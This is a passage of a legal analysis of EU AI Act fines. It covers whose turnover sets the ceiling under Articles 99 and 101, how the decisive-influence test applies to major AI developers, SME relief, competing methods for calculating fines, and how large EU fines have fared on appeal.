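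Article 99 does refer to a single company when it lists the factors for setting the amount of a fine. One factor is the turnover of "the operator committing the infringement", and the Act defines operators as providers, deployers and other individual actors. The drafters probably meant different things by "undertaking" and "operator", with the undertaking used to set the ceiling and the operator's size helping to set the fine, although a company could argue that its own turnover should count for both.

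### Several providers in one undertaking

The best evidence of what "undertaking" means in Article 99 is an amendment to Article 75(1), although it does not concern turnover. Article 75(1) defines the AI systems that the AI Office supervises, and it now covers cases where the providers of the model and the system form "part of the same undertaking". Recital 31 in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Omnibus repeats this. An undertaking that contains several providers cannot be a single company, so the amended Act uses the word in its competition law sense at least once.

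The phrase entered the text during negotiations:

| Date | Version | Whose model and system the AI Office supervises |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 2025 | Commission's proposal | The same provider's |
| 12 February 2026 | Council's second compromise text | Article: the same provider's, or those of providers in the same undertaking. Recital: the same provider's |
| 5 March 2026 | Council's third compromise text | Providers in the same undertaking, in both the article and the recital |
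| 26 March 2026 | Parliament's amendments | Providers in the same group of undertakings |
| 16 June 2026 | Agreed text, as Parliament adopted it | Providers in the same undertaking, in both the article and the recital |

The second compromise text is the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), and the third is the Council's revision of that document (2026). The phrase may be slightly older than the second text. In *Omnibus VII* (2026), a January note from the Council of the EU on the first version, the Council presidency described Article 75(1) as covering models and systems from "the same provider". But it used the same description in its note on the third version, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2026), when the phrase was certainly in the text. The January note therefore does not prove that the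 phrase was missing from the first version.

The presidency said the March change to the recital was meant to clarify which systems the AI Office supervises and which remain with national authorities. It did not link the change to the size of fines. A company could fairly object that lawmakers never meant to settle whose turnover counts when they divided up supervision.

A&O Shearman (2026), a law firm, reported during the negotiations that Parliament's version referred to providers in the same "group of undertakings", while the Council's referred to the same undertaking. The firm treated this as a difference over the AI Office's powers and did not discuss fines. But Parliament's wording would have implied that each company is an undertaking and that a group contains several, which would have helped a developer argue that the "undertaking" in Article 99 is one company. However, the GDPR also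 uses "group of undertakings", and the Court still counted the whole group. In June, Parliament dropped its amendments and adopted the text agreed with the Council (European Parliament, 2026).

The phrase matters most in cases that the AI Office handles itself. Suppose one subsidiary trains a model and another sells a chatbot built on it. The AI Office has jurisdiction over the chatbot only because the two subsidiaries belong to the same undertaking. If it finds that the seller breached the Act, it fines the seller under Article 75c, using a percentage that applies to an "undertaking". If only the seller's turnover counted, the word would have two meanings in one proceeding. The Court rejected a similar difference in meaning in *YKK*.

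Articles 99 and 75c therefore very probably base the maximum fine on the turnover of the whole economic unit. National courts could still disagree on this in cases brought by national authorities, until one of them refers the question to the Court of Justice.

### Article 101 and "their" turnover

Article 101, which applies to the largest AI models, is a harder case. Some commentators assume that the whole group's turnover counts. Christoph's estimate for Alphabet, for example, applies the 3% to group turnover.

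The wording of Article 101 favours counting only the single company's turnover. The article allows fines on "providers", and the definition reproduced by the Future of Life Institute makes a provider "a natural or legal person, public authority, agency or other body". A corporate group is not a legal person. The Commission could argue that an economic unit is an "other body", but the GDPR defines a controller with the same list, and in *Deutsche Wohnen* the Court did not use the concept of an undertaking to decide who can be fined. Under the GDPR, the group's turnover counts only because the fining article uses the word "undertaking", which Article 101 does not contain.

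In its decision on X, the Commission read "provider" in the DSA as the whole economic unit. The Commission would find that harder under the AI Act, which defines "provider" and, unlike the DSA, does not define turnover. Winning the pending case over X would help the Commission, but would not settle what Article 101 means.

The Omnibus helps the Commission a great deal under Article 99 but makes its case harder under Article 101. Article 75(1) distinguishes between "the same provider" and "providers forming part of the same undertaking". The second phrase would be unnecessary if a provider were already the whole economic unit. The Act therefore appears to treat each company in a group as a separate provider, so "their turnover" most naturally means each provider's own turnover. Lawmakers also did not add "undertaking" to Article 101 when they amended Article 99 and wrote Article 75c, although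 they had an obvious chance to do so.

The scope of Article 101 also supports the narrow reading. Article 99 applies the percentage only to undertakings, but Article 101 applies it to every provider, including any that do not run a business, so the drafters seem to have had the individual provider in mind.

The narrow reading, however, produces odd results. If the chatbot of the developer with €400 million in turnover fails to tell people that they are talking to a machine, the maximum fine is €3 billion, because Article 75c counts the whole group's turnover of €100 billion. If the developer fails to assess whether the underlying model could cause large-scale harm, the maximum under the narrow reading would be €15 million. The Act sets the same percentage and the same fixed sum for both breaches, so it is hard to believe that lawmakers wanted the maximum for the second to be 200 times lower.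 Article 101 also requires fines to be dissuasive, and €15 million would not deter a group of that size.

The Commission can also base a fine on the group's turnover without relying on the meaning of "undertaking". If a research subsidiary trains a model for its parent and the parent sells it under its own brand, the parent is itself a provider. Its "total worldwide turnover" would most naturally be the figure in its consolidated accounts, which include its subsidiaries. The narrow reading would then protect only groups that keep the parent's name off the product and sell it through a subsidiary.

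The wording of Article 101 favours the developer. The group reading is still somewhat more likely to prevail, because the Court gives a lot of weight to a law's purpose and would be reluctant to cap the fine at €15 million for a group with sales of €100 billion. But the question is much closer than under Article 99, and foreseeability is a more serious objection, because Article 101 neither uses the word that the Court interpreted in the GDPR cases nor relies on a definition that leads back to it.

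The Commission never had to calculate the group's turnover in X's case, but it may have to for a small AI subsidiary. If a provider's own turnover is below €500 million, a fine above €15 million is lawful only if other companies' sales count towards the limit. The Court would have to decide whether they do once the first such fine is imposed.

### How the test applies to five developers

If the whole economic unit's turnover counts, competition law's test of decisive influence determines which companies belong to it. Ownership of AI companies changes quickly, so the facts below include dates where they are likely to change.

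**Google DeepMind** is the simplest case. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and merged it with its own research team in 2023. Alphabet owns Google, so the *Akzo* presumption applies at each level of ownership and Alphabet's turnover counts. On Christoph's figure, the ceiling under Article 101 is above €9 billion.

The dispute over "their turnover" might make little difference to Google, since Google accounts for nearly all of Alphabet's sales. It would matter if the provider were DeepMind's British company. That company has earned most of its revenue by selling research services to other companies in the group, so its turnover depends more on the group's internal prices than on how widely Google's models are used.

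SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, bought **xAI**, the developer of the Grok chatbot, in February 2026. If SpaceX owns all of xAI, the presumption applies and SpaceX's turnover counts. In mid-2025, before the purchase, Musk forecast SpaceX revenue of about $15.5 billion for that year. Based on that figure, the maximum fine would be about $465 million for breaking the rules on models and almost $1.1 billion for a banned practice.

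It is less clear whether the unit extends beyond SpaceX. In the X decision, the Commission treated Musk personally as part of the provider. If it did so again, it might try to include Tesla, which had revenue of $97.7 billion in 2024. This would raise the ceiling on the fine roughly sevenfold. Musk owns well under half of Tesla, so the Commission could not presume that he exercises decisive influence over it and would have to prove it. His role as chief executive is evidence of that influence. Tesla could rely on *Sumal* to argue that its car business has no specific link to a breach involving a chatbot, although the Commission rejected a similar argument from X.

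Under the reasoning in *YKK*, SpaceX's turnover should not raise the ceiling on fines for anything xAI did before SpaceX bought it. The Commission could answer that Musk controlled both companies all along and that they were already one unit, which would again raise the question of whether his other businesses' turnover counts.

**OpenAI** shows that the size of a stake does not always indicate who controls a company. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it announced that the non-profit OpenAI Foundation held about 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%. Later share sales will have changed these percentages. The foundation controls the company because it appoints the board and can remove directors. Competition law can treat a non-profit as part of an undertaking if it involves itself in managing a business it controls. However, including the foundation would add little turnover, since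 it has hardly any sales of its own.

Counting Microsoft's revenue as well as OpenAI's would raise the maximum fine under Article 101 from roughly $400 million to almost $9 billion. OpenAI's revenue for 2025 was about $13 billion, and Microsoft's was $281.7 billion in the year to June 2025.

With a stake of this size, the Commission would need evidence that Microsoft actually decides OpenAI's conduct on the market, alone or with others. It could cite the fact that Microsoft supplies much of OpenAI's computing power and has rights to its technology. In Fuji's case, the General Court also considered a supply relationship, but alongside shared managers and a say over important decisions. Microsoft does not appoint OpenAI's board, and it accounts for its stake as an investment in a company it influences but does not control.

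The Commission concluded in 2024 that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control of OpenAI. In March 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority found that Microsoft had a material influence over OpenAI's policy but did not control it. Both authorities were applying merger law and reached their conclusions before OpenAI's restructuring. Still, "control" in EU merger law means the possibility of exercising decisive influence, and a regulator that has found no such possibility will find it hard to argue that Microsoft actually exercised that influence.

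Microsoft sells assistants built on OpenAI's models, and the same question affects who supervises them. If the two companies were one undertaking, the AI Office would supervise those assistants under Article 75(1). If they are separate, national authorities mostly do, except where an assistant is part of a very large platform or search engine such as Bing. The AI Office will therefore have to take a view on whether some of these companies form one undertaking well before it fines anyone, and it could hardly take the opposite view when it counts their turnover.

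**Anthropic**, the developer of Claude, has taken billions of dollars from both Amazon and Google. Google held a 14% stake, with no voting rights and no board seat, according to court documents reported in March 2025. In November 2024, the UK authority had concluded that Google did not have material influence over Anthropic, which is a lower standard than control. Both investors also supply Anthropic with computing power, but a supply contract and a minority stake without votes are weak evidence of decisive influence. Control by an investor is even less plausible because a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company can choose a majority of its directors. On these facts, only Anthropic's own turnover counts. This could change if an investor gained votes or vetoes over strategy, or placed its own people in management.

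OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing very fast, so for them the year in which turnover is measured may matter as much as which companies' turnover is counted. The maximum fine depends on turnover in the "preceding financial year". If this means the year before the decision, as in competition law, the maximum fine for a company whose sales double every year doubles with each year the investigation lasts.

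**Alibaba**, which develops the Qwen models, is a Chinese group with a listed parent. If the whole group's revenue of about $137 billion counts, the maximum fine is about $4.1 billion under Article 101 and $9.6 billion for a banned practice. Alibaba, like other Chinese internet groups, holds some of its businesses through contracts instead of shares, because Chinese law restricts foreign ownership. The presumption for wholly owned subsidiaries would probably still apply to those businesses, because the contracts typically let the parent direct how the formal shareholders vote, and in *Goldman Sachs* the Court held that control of all the votes is enough. Alibaba also includes these businesses in its consolidated accounts, so it would struggle to argue that they are independent.

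| Developer | Who probably belongs to the undertaking | Main uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet and its subsidiaries | Which company is the provider, if Article 101 counts only the provider's turnover |
| xAI | SpaceX and its subsidiaries | Whether Musk and his other companies count |
| OpenAI | OpenAI and its foundation | Whether Microsoft has decisive influence |
| Anthropic | Anthropic alone | Whether any investor gains more control |
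| Alibaba | The listed parent and the businesses it controls | Businesses held by contract |

### Can a large group's subsidiary claim small-firm relief?

For SMEs, the ceiling under Article 99 is the lower of the fixed sum and the percentage of turnover. A small subsidiary of a very large group would therefore benefit from qualifying as an SME, and the Omnibus gives it a basis for arguing that it does.

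The new definition refers only to Article 2 of the Annex to Recommendation 2003/361/EC, the Commission's standard definition of an SME. Article 2 sets the size limits, such as fewer than 250 staff, but the rules on groups are in later articles. Article 3 distinguishes between independent enterprises, "partner" enterprises (broadly, those with a stake of at least 25% between them) and "linked" enterprises, where one controls the other. Article 6 requires an enterprise to add to its own staff and turnover all of those of its linked enterprises and a proportionate share of those of its partners. A subsidiary with 100 staff in a group of 100,000 is therefore not an SME under the full Annex, though it might be if only Article 2 applied.

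The relief would be worth a lot to such a subsidiary. If it has a turnover of €40 million and the group has €100 billion, the ceilings are:

| | Banned practice | Other listed breach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No relief, group's turnover counts | €7 billion | €3 billion |
| Relief, group's turnover counts | €35 million | €15 million |
| Relief, only the subsidiary's turnover counts | €2.8 million | €1.2 million |

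In the middle row, the subsidiary accepts that it belongs to a huge undertaking but still claims to be an SME. The ceiling is then the lower of the two figures, which is the fixed sum, so it falls from billions to millions even though the group's turnover counts.

The subsidiary could also point to Article 63, which lets SMEs use a simpler quality management system only if they have no partner or linked enterprises. That condition would seem unnecessary if the definition of an SME already excluded members of large groups. The Council presidency restored this condition in the February draft. Its explanatory note, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2026), says the aim was to prevent bigger enterprises or groups from using the provision to bypass some of their obligations. This could imply that the presidency thought such companies might otherwise qualify.

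The argument is weaker than it looks because the condition in Article 63 has a purpose whether or not the definition covers groups. The condition is stricter than the Annex, since it excludes even small companies in small groups. For example, two linked firms with 20 staff each are SMEs under the full Annex, but neither can use the simpler system.

Recital 6 of the Omnibus also states that the definition should correspond to the one in the Annex, without singling out Article 2. Article 2 is difficult to apply alone, since it sets limits on staff and turnover but later articles set out how to count them. When the Court of Justice interpreted the recommendation in *HaTeFo* (2014), it looked at whether companies formed a single economic unit, so that only genuinely independent small firms would benefit. A subsidiary of a large group will therefore probably not get the relief. The definition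 of a small mid-cap raises the same problem, because it cites only one point of its own Annex.

If the full Annex applies, some independent start-ups will also lose the relief. Suppose a technology company with a turnover of €100 billion buys 30% of a start-up with sales of €10 million. If the investor has no decisive influence over the start-up, the two are separate undertakings and only the start-up's €10 million counts towards the percentage. But the investor is still a partner enterprise, so the start-up has to add 30% of the investor's staff and turnover when it checks whether it is an SME, which puts it far over the limits. Its maximum fine for a banned practice rises from €700,000 to €35 million, three and a half times its annual sales. The Annex makes exceptions for some investors, including venture capital firms and universities, but a large technology company investing directly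 would not normally qualify.

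## How might an AI Act fine be set below the ceiling?

The turnover calculation gives only the maximum fine, whichever companies' turnover counts. The AI Act lists factors that regulators must consider when they choose an amount below that maximum, but it does not rank them or provide a formula.

### The factors in the Act

Article 99(7) has the longer list. It binds national authorities, and Article 75c extends it to the AI Office's fines over AI systems. Article 101(1) has a much shorter list for providers of general-purpose models. The table follows the Future of Life Institute's copy of Article 99 and the European Commission's copy of Article 101:

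| Factor | AI systems (Article 99) | Models (Article 101) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nature, gravity and duration | Listed | Listed |
| Number of people affected and damage to them | Listed | Not listed |
| Intent or negligence | Listed | Required for any fine |
| Size, turnover and market share | Listed | Not listed |
| Money gained or losses avoided | Listed | Not listed |
| Technical and organisational precautions | Listed | Not listed |
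| Cooperation, self-reporting, help for those harmed | Listed | Not listed |
| Fines already imposed for the same conduct | Listed | Not listed |
| Commitments to the Commission or in a code of practice | Not listed | Listed |

The short list gives the Commission more freedom because "gravity" is broad enough to cover harm, gain and much else. The Commission can probably consider the group's wealth too, since Article 101 requires fines to be effective, proportionate and dissuasive, the same requirement the Court of Justice relied on in *ILVA*.

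The factor on earlier fines matters because one AI product can easily break several laws. If a data protection authority has already fined a company for the way its chatbot handles personal data, an authority fining the same conduct under Article 99 has to take that fine into account, but does not have to deduct it from its own.

Neither list includes the company's record of past infringements, which is a standard reason to increase a fine in competition and data protection law. Regulators can still treat it as an aggravating factor, since Article 99 lets them consider any others that apply.

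### No published method so far

As of early December 2026, the European Commission does not appear to have published or announced guidelines on calculating AI Act fines. In its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission promised more detailed acts on how it would use its enforcement powers, but Article 101 requires those acts to cover only procedure.

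In October 2026 the Commission consulted on a draft regulation for its new powers over AI systems. The draft covers access to the evidence, business secrets and time limits for fines, according to *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock on Google* (Rijo, 2026). None of these provisions affects the size of a fine.

The two most developed methods the AI Office could borrow are the Commission's own method for competition fines and the European Data Protection Board's five-step method for GDPR fines. Neither binds the AI Office or the national authorities that enforce the AI Act.

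### The competition method

The Commission has calculated competition fines under the same guidelines since 2006. It starts from the company's sales of the product concerned, usually in the last full business year of the infringement. The European Commission takes up to 30% of those sales, depending on gravity, and multiplies the result by the length of the infringement:

basic amount = g × S × D

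Here g is the gravity percentage, S is one year's affected sales and D is the duration in years. For cartels, g starts at 15%.

The Commission then adds a one-time "entry fee" of 15% to 25% of a year's affected sales in cartel cases, and can do so for other particularly harmful infringements. It also raises the fine for repeat offenders, for example, and lowers it for companies that played a limited role. It applies the 10% ceiling only after these adjustments.

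In cartel cases, the Commission applies some discounts after the ceiling. The first cartel member to bring it enough evidence can avoid the fine entirely, later ones can get up to 50% off, and companies that settle get 10% off.

The method for setting EU competition fines has changed once. According to *Rough justice?*, an article in the *Common Market Law Review*, the European Commission's 1998 guidelines used lump sums, and the 2006 version tied fines more closely to sales in the affected market. *Fines for breaking EU Competition Law*, a November 2011 Commission factsheet, says the old guidelines had produced fines that were too low for large companies, especially in long cartels covering many products.

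The Commission is reviewing Regulation 1/2003, the law that lets it fine companies for antitrust violations. MLex's *EU antitrust review to be published by European Commission in Q3 2026* (2025) reported plans for a proposal in the third quarter of 2026, with agreement among member states no earlier than 2027. The AI Office would be borrowing from a system whose legal basis may soon change.

### One infringement, two methods

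Suppose a developer fails for two years to assess whether its model could cause large-scale harm. The model brings in €200 million a year in the EU. The developer belongs to a group with a turnover of €100 billion, and the whole group's turnover counts, so the ceiling is €3 billion.

With a gravity percentage of 10%, the competition method gives:

0.10 × €200 million × 2 = €40 million

The data protection method starts from the ceiling instead. For an infringement of medium seriousness, the starting amount is 10% to 20% of €3 billion, or €300 million to €600 million, which is 7.5 to 15 times as much for the same conduct.

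Treating the case as more serious under the competition method would not close the gap. Even with the highest gravity percentage (30%) and the highest entry fee (25%), the fine would be €170 million before any adjustment for aggravating circumstances.

For a small developer, the order reverses. The second column below assumes the same model and the same infringement, but the developer is independent and has a total turnover of €400 million:

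| | Developer in a group with €100 billion turnover | Independent developer with €400 million turnover |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ceiling under Article 101 | €3 billion | €15 million |
| Competition method | €40 million | €40 million, cut to €15 million by the ceiling |
| Data protection method, medium seriousness | €300 million to €600 million | €0.6 million to €3 million |

The last figure includes the Board's optional reduction for companies of this size. The competition method gives both developers the same basic amount because their sales were equal. Under the data protection method, the large group's fine starts at least 100 times higher, because the ceiling is 200 times higher and the group gets no reduction for size.

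These figures are illustrative, and a regulator using either method could change them substantially. As a rough check, the Commission's Digital Markets Act fines on Apple, Meta and Google were each around 1.4% of that law's ceiling. The same share of the ceiling in this example would be about €42 million. The Digital Services Act fines on Temu and AliExpress were about 7% of the ceiling, which would be about €210 million here.

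However, those laws have higher ceilings than Article 101, so a comparison by share of turnover gives larger amounts. Apple's fine was about 0.14% of its group's turnover and AliExpress's about 0.43%, which would be €140 million and €430 million for this group. Past fines are therefore consistent with any amount from the competition method's result to the middle of the data protection range.

### Why AI cases fit the methods badly

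The competition method requires a figure for affected sales, and some AI products have no sales. Developers offer free versions of their chatbots, and some let anyone download their models for free, as Alibaba has done with many of its Qwen models. For a product with no sales, a fine calculated as 10% of sales would be zero, however serious the infringement.

The European Commission could look for indirect revenue. Its 2025 guidelines treat a nominally free model as a source of money, for example, when the developer hosts it on a site with advertising, and generally when users have to provide personal data. The Commission wrote this to decide which open-source models are exempt from some duties, but the same reasoning would apply to fines. The Commission would still have to estimate the revenue.

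Even losses of billions don't reduce a fine under either method, because both depend on sales or turnover rather than profit. Competition law allows a reduction for inability to pay, but only in exceptional circumstances. The company has to show, among other things, that the fine would seriously threaten its viability and that insolvency would destroy much of the value of its assets. A loss-making developer that can raise more money from investors would struggle to prove this.

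Fast growth distorts the calculation as well. If the model in the example had earned €100 million in its first year and €200 million in its second, 10% of its actual sales over the two years would be €30 million. The formula gives €40 million because it uses the second year's sales for both years. The Commission's 2011 factsheet allows a more typical year to be used when turnover changes a lot, but no year is typical for a company whose sales double every year.

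It can also be hard to tell which sales come from the model and which count as European. The law firm Fieldfisher notes that deciding which sales to include is not straightforward even for ordinary goods. A developer may sell access to one model through a single interface to customers worldwide. An American software company might buy that access and use it to serve users in France, in which case the developer's accounts would show the sale as American.

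The same model may also write summaries in the group's search engine. If the search engine earned €20 billion a year in the EU and the Commission counted all of it, the competition method would give a fine of about €4 billion, which is above the ceiling. The choice of which sales to count would then affect the fine far more than the gravity percentage.

For cartels that extend beyond Europe, the 2006 guidelines let the Commission work out each company's share of the wider market and apply that share to total European sales. This rule suits several sellers of the same chemical, but it is less useful when one developer broke the law alone.

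Sales are a poorer guide to harm under the AI Act's rules on large-scale risk than in competition cases. The Commission uses affected sales in competition cases because they are a reasonable guide to the damage. Its factsheet cites an OECD estimate that cartels typically raise prices by 15% to 20%, so customers lose more when sales are higher and the cartel lasts longer. The AI Act's rules are meant to prevent events that may never happen. A developer that skips a safety assessment may cause no loss or an enormous one, whether its sales are high or low.

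Duration can mislead in the same way. Suppose the developer releases a very dangerous version of the model without testing it and withdraws it after two weeks. At 10% gravity, the competition formula gives a fine of less than €800,000. An entry fee would add €30 million to €50 million, which is a good reason to include one in any AI formula. The fee was introduced in competition law for a similar reason, to deter companies from even trying out a cartel.

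A regulator could instead ask what fine would make the infringement unprofitable. If G is what the company gains by breaking the rule and p is the probability that it is fined, deterrence requires:

fine > G / p

If skipping the assessment saves €10 million and the chance of a fine is one in five, the fine has to exceed €50 million to make skipping it unprofitable, so the €40 million from the competition method would be too low. In practice, the chance of a fine is unknown, and the main gain from skipping safety work may be an earlier release, which is hard to value. Article 99 lists such gains as a factor, but the regulator can set a fine without calculating them.

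The data protection method avoids most of these problems because it does not require affected sales or an estimate of damage. However, it makes the fine depend heavily on the size of the group, even if the model is a minor part of the group's business. The method also relies on the ceiling, so the unresolved question of whose turnover counts under Article 101 would affect every fine, not only the largest.

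### What signing the code of practice is worth

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary document that sets out how developers can meet their duties on transparency, copyright and safety. Most large Western developers signed it. Meta refused, the marketing news site PPC Land reported at the time.

Article 101 requires the Commission to take commitments in codes of practice into account when it sets a fine, but the Commission can do so and still decide against a reduction. Under its less definite 2025 guidelines, the Commission "may" treat commitments as a mitigating factor, depending on the circumstances, if the developer has implemented them in line with the code. Signing a code without implementing it therefore does little to lower a fine.

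No percentage has been published, so a developer can't calculate how much the code would reduce a fine, whereas a cartel member can calculate the reduction for settling. If the code's reduction were also 10%, it would save €4 million in the example under the competition method, or €30 million to €60 million under the data protection method.

Signing the code probably lowers the chance of a fine more than it lowers the size of one. For signatories, the Commission says it will focus on whether they follow the code. Other developers have to explain how they comply, for instance by comparing their measures with the code's, and may receive more requests for information and access to their models. Each request creates another risk of a fine, for example if the developer gives a misleading answer.

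The benefit covers only the chapters a developer accepts. xAI, for example, signed only the chapter on safety and security in 2025, so its signature does not help it show that it complies with the copyright rules.

Signing could also count against a developer that breaks its promises. A company that committed in writing to a safety assessment can hardly deny negligence by claiming it did not know one was expected. This risk seems smaller than the benefit of signing, since a large developer that did not sign would find it almost as hard to claim ignorance.

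### A published formula or case-by-case discretion?

The usual argument for a formula is that companies can respond to a penalty only if they have some idea of what it will be. Europe's competition authorities call for transparency and a degree of predictability on these grounds in their agreed principles (copy from France's Autorité de la concurrence, 2020). They add that companies respond more to fines when they understand how authorities calculate them, provided the fines are high enough to deter.

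Equal treatment is another reason for the Commission to publish a method for setting fines. If the AI Office fines one developer €40 million and another €400 million, outsiders need a method to judge whether the difference is justified. Most of the largest developers are American or Chinese, so some will accuse the Commission of bias whatever it does. Publishing the method before the first case would make that accusation harder to sustain.

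However, a company that can calculate its fine in advance may treat it as a cost of doing business. According to the competition authorities' principles, some uncertainty about the final amount can be useful. This supports leaving the amount somewhat open, but not keeping the whole method secret. The 2006 guidelines already leave the amount somewhat open by allowing a gravity percentage anywhere up to 30% and expressly permitting departures from the method.

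A better reason to wait is that the regime is new. The AI Office sent its first formal information requests only in August 2026, so it has no decided cases to show what a typical infringement looks like. Earlier regimes also began without a formula. The Commission could fine cartels from 1962 but published its first general guidelines in 1998, and the European Data Protection Board adopted its method five years after the GDPR began to apply. The 1998 guidelines proved too lenient towards large companies, and the Commission took eight years to replace them.

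The case for a common method is strongest for national authorities. Because 27 countries apply Article 99, a company could be fined very different amounts for the same infringement depending on which country handles it. The Data Protection Board wrote its guidelines to reduce that kind of variation. The Commission has less need for a common method because it decides its own cases centrally and can compare each one with earlier cases.

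When the Commission issues its first AI fines, it will probably list its reasons and announce an amount without showing a calculation, as it did with X. Its decisions would be much more useful if it also disclosed which sales or turnover it started from and how much each factor changed the result. That would help other developers plan without committing the AI Office to a formula it has not yet tested.

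## How many large fines survive appeal and get paid?

A company can challenge a fine in court, and it often does not pay until the case ends. Large cases take years, and courts reduce or cancel some fines. The appeal route depends on who imposed the fine.

### Two court systems

Companies challenge Commission fines, including any from the AI Office, in the General Court. The losing side can then appeal to the Court of Justice, but only on points of law.

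The General Court first checks whether the decision is lawful, and can annul it if the Commission misread the law, lacked evidence or treated the company unfairly. It also has "unlimited jurisdiction" over the amount, which means it can set a higher or lower fine itself even if the decision is lawful, though it very rarely increases one.

Appeals against national fines go to national courts. The AI Act requires countries to provide an effective judicial remedy, but when a fine is flawed, some courts set a new amount themselves and others send the case back to the regulator. An appeal can also increase the fine. The Danish High Court, for example, raised the furniture chain ILVA's fine from 100,000 to 1.5 million kroner.

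### Five large competition fines

The Commission's competition fines on technology companies are the best available guide to how its AI fines might fare. Five of the largest have had these results:

| Case | Fine first imposed | Amount now standing | Latest result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intel | €1.06 billion (2009) | €237 million | General Court cut a replacement fine, December 2025 |
| Google Shopping | €2.4 billion (2017) | €2.4 billion | Court of Justice upheld it, September 2024 |
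| Qualcomm | €997 million (2018) | None | General Court annulled it, June 2022 |
| Google Android | €4.34 billion (2018) | €4.125 billion | Court of Justice upheld it, July 2026 |
| Google AdSense | €1.49 billion (2019) | None | General Court annulled it, September 2024; the Commission's appeal is pending |

About €6.8 billion of the €10.3 billion the Commission imposed still stands, or roughly two thirds, but only two of the five fines survived at or near their full size. These five are famous abuse-of-dominance cases, not a random sample, and they leave out cartel fines, where many companies settle and never appeal. Clifford Chance's *EU General Court annulled the EC's decision imposing a near-billion euro fine* (2022) describes the Qualcomm judgment as a rare full annulment even among dominance cases, so the overall survival rate is probably higher than two in five.

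The Commission's two successes against Google took years to become final. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice upholds the fine of €2.4 billion* (2024) announced the end of the Shopping case seven years after the fine. The Android case took eight years. According to the Court of Justice's *Google Android* (2026), the General Court had rejected one part of the Commission's case, which concerned Google sharing advertising revenue with phone makers and network operators that agreed to pre-install only its search engine. The General Court recalculated the fine itself and reduced it by 5%. On 2 July 2026 the Court of Justice endorsed both the new amount and the General Court's reasons for it.

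Intel also defeated part of the case against it, with a much larger effect. The General Court upheld the whole fine in 2014, but the Court of Justice set that judgment aside in 2017. In 2022 the General Court annulled the Commission's findings on loyalty rebates but not those on "naked restrictions", which required Intel's customers to delay, limit or stop selling computers with a rival's chips. The Commission then imposed a new fine of €376 million for the naked restrictions alone.

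In December 2025 the General Court found the new decision lawful but reduced Intel's fine to €237 million, 22% of the original fine imposed 16 years earlier. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Microprocessors market* (2025) attributes the reduction to the relatively small number of computers affected by the restrictions and a 12-month gap between some of them. Paul, Weiss' *EU Court Reduces Intel's Fine for Naked Restrictions in CPU Market* sees this latest cut, of almost 40%, as confirmation that the court is willing to reassess the Commission's calculations.

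Qualcomm, which makes chips for phones, won on both procedure and evidence. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Abuse of dominance on the LTE chipsets market* (2022), the Commission had not properly recorded meetings and calls with third parties. It had also dropped one of two markets from its allegations without letting Qualcomm respond, even though the change affected Qualcomm's economic evidence. The Commission argued that Qualcomm's payments discouraged Apple from buying rival chips, but Apple had no technical alternative to Qualcomm's chips for most of its needs. The Commission did not appeal the ruling.

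The AdSense case concerned contracts that limited websites' use of search ads from Google's rivals. The General Court agreed with most of the Commission's findings but annulled the entire decision. *Google AdSense* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2024) explains that the Commission had added up the length of successive contracts without checking whether websites could have switched at each renewal. The Commission also lacked market data for 2016, the last year of the alleged infringement.

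That fine could be reinstated. In a non-binding opinion on 12 November 2026, Advocate General Juliane Kokott advised the Court of Justice to set the judgment aside and send the case back to the General Court, as EU Law Radar's *Case C-826/24 P, Commission v Google* reports. Kokott thinks the General Court was wrong to require proof that each of the three types of clause had excluded rivals. But Kokott also wants any eventual fine reduced, according to EconoTimes' *EU Court Adviser Urges New Review of Google's €1.49 Billion AdSense Fine* (2026).

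Schrepel (2026), in *The dog that did not bark (Google AdSense, C‑826/24 P)*, points out that Kokott would require less of the Commission than its own guidelines now do. Under those guidelines, published in September 2026, the Commission will typically look at how long exclusive contracts last and, as appropriate, at renewal terms and customers' rights to leave.

AI Act fines should be less likely to be overturned for this reason. For example, the Commission can fine a developer for not publishing a summary of its training data without showing any effect on a market. Disputes over whether a developer assessed risks adequately will be harder for the Commission. The procedural errors in Qualcomm could easily recur, since the AI Office will talk to outside researchers and competitors, and its view of a case may change as it learns more about a model.

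### Amazon's €746 million fine

Amazon's case shows that a regulator can be right about the infringement and still lose the fine. The case began in May 2018, when the French digital rights group La Quadrature du Net complained about targeted advertising. Luxembourg's data protection authority, the CNPD, led the case because Amazon has its European base there. In July 2021 the CNPD fined Amazon €746 million and ordered it to change its practices, with a penalty of €746,000 for each day of delay.

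Amazon appealed that October. In March 2025 Luxembourg's Administrative Tribunal upheld the decision in full (CNPD, 2025). Amazon appealed again, and on 12 March 2026 the Administrative Court annulled the fine.

The court agreed with the regulator on most of the infringements. Amazon had claimed a "legitimate interest" in using people's data to target ads, which can replace consent under the GDPR, but the court held that this did not justify the processing. According to PPC Land's *Why Amazon no longer has to pay its €746m GDPR fine* (2026), the court also confirmed that Amazon's privacy notices were inadequate and that the company had breached people's rights to see, correct and erase their data.

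The fine failed for two reasons, either of which would have been enough. First, the CNPD had never examined whether Amazon was at fault. In December 2023, the Court of Justice ruled in *Deutsche Wohnen* and a parallel Lithuanian case that any GDPR fine requires intent or negligence. The CNPD had issued its decision more than two years earlier, but the requirement still bound it because the Court's interpretation of a law normally applies from the day the law took effect. The CNPD had written that the infringements were unintentional and that Amazon had acted in good faith, but it used this only to adjust the amount.

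Second, the CNPD had not considered whether a reprimand, an order or another measure would be more suitable than a fine. It had described fines as "the rule" in its court submissions. The Administrative Court said the regulator had to make a real choice, but did not say that a fine was wrong.

In a smaller error, the CNPD found in its final decision that Amazon had separately breached the right to object to data processing, without first giving Amazon a chance to answer that charge. The court excluded this finding. The General Court had raised a similar objection to the changed allegations against Qualcomm.

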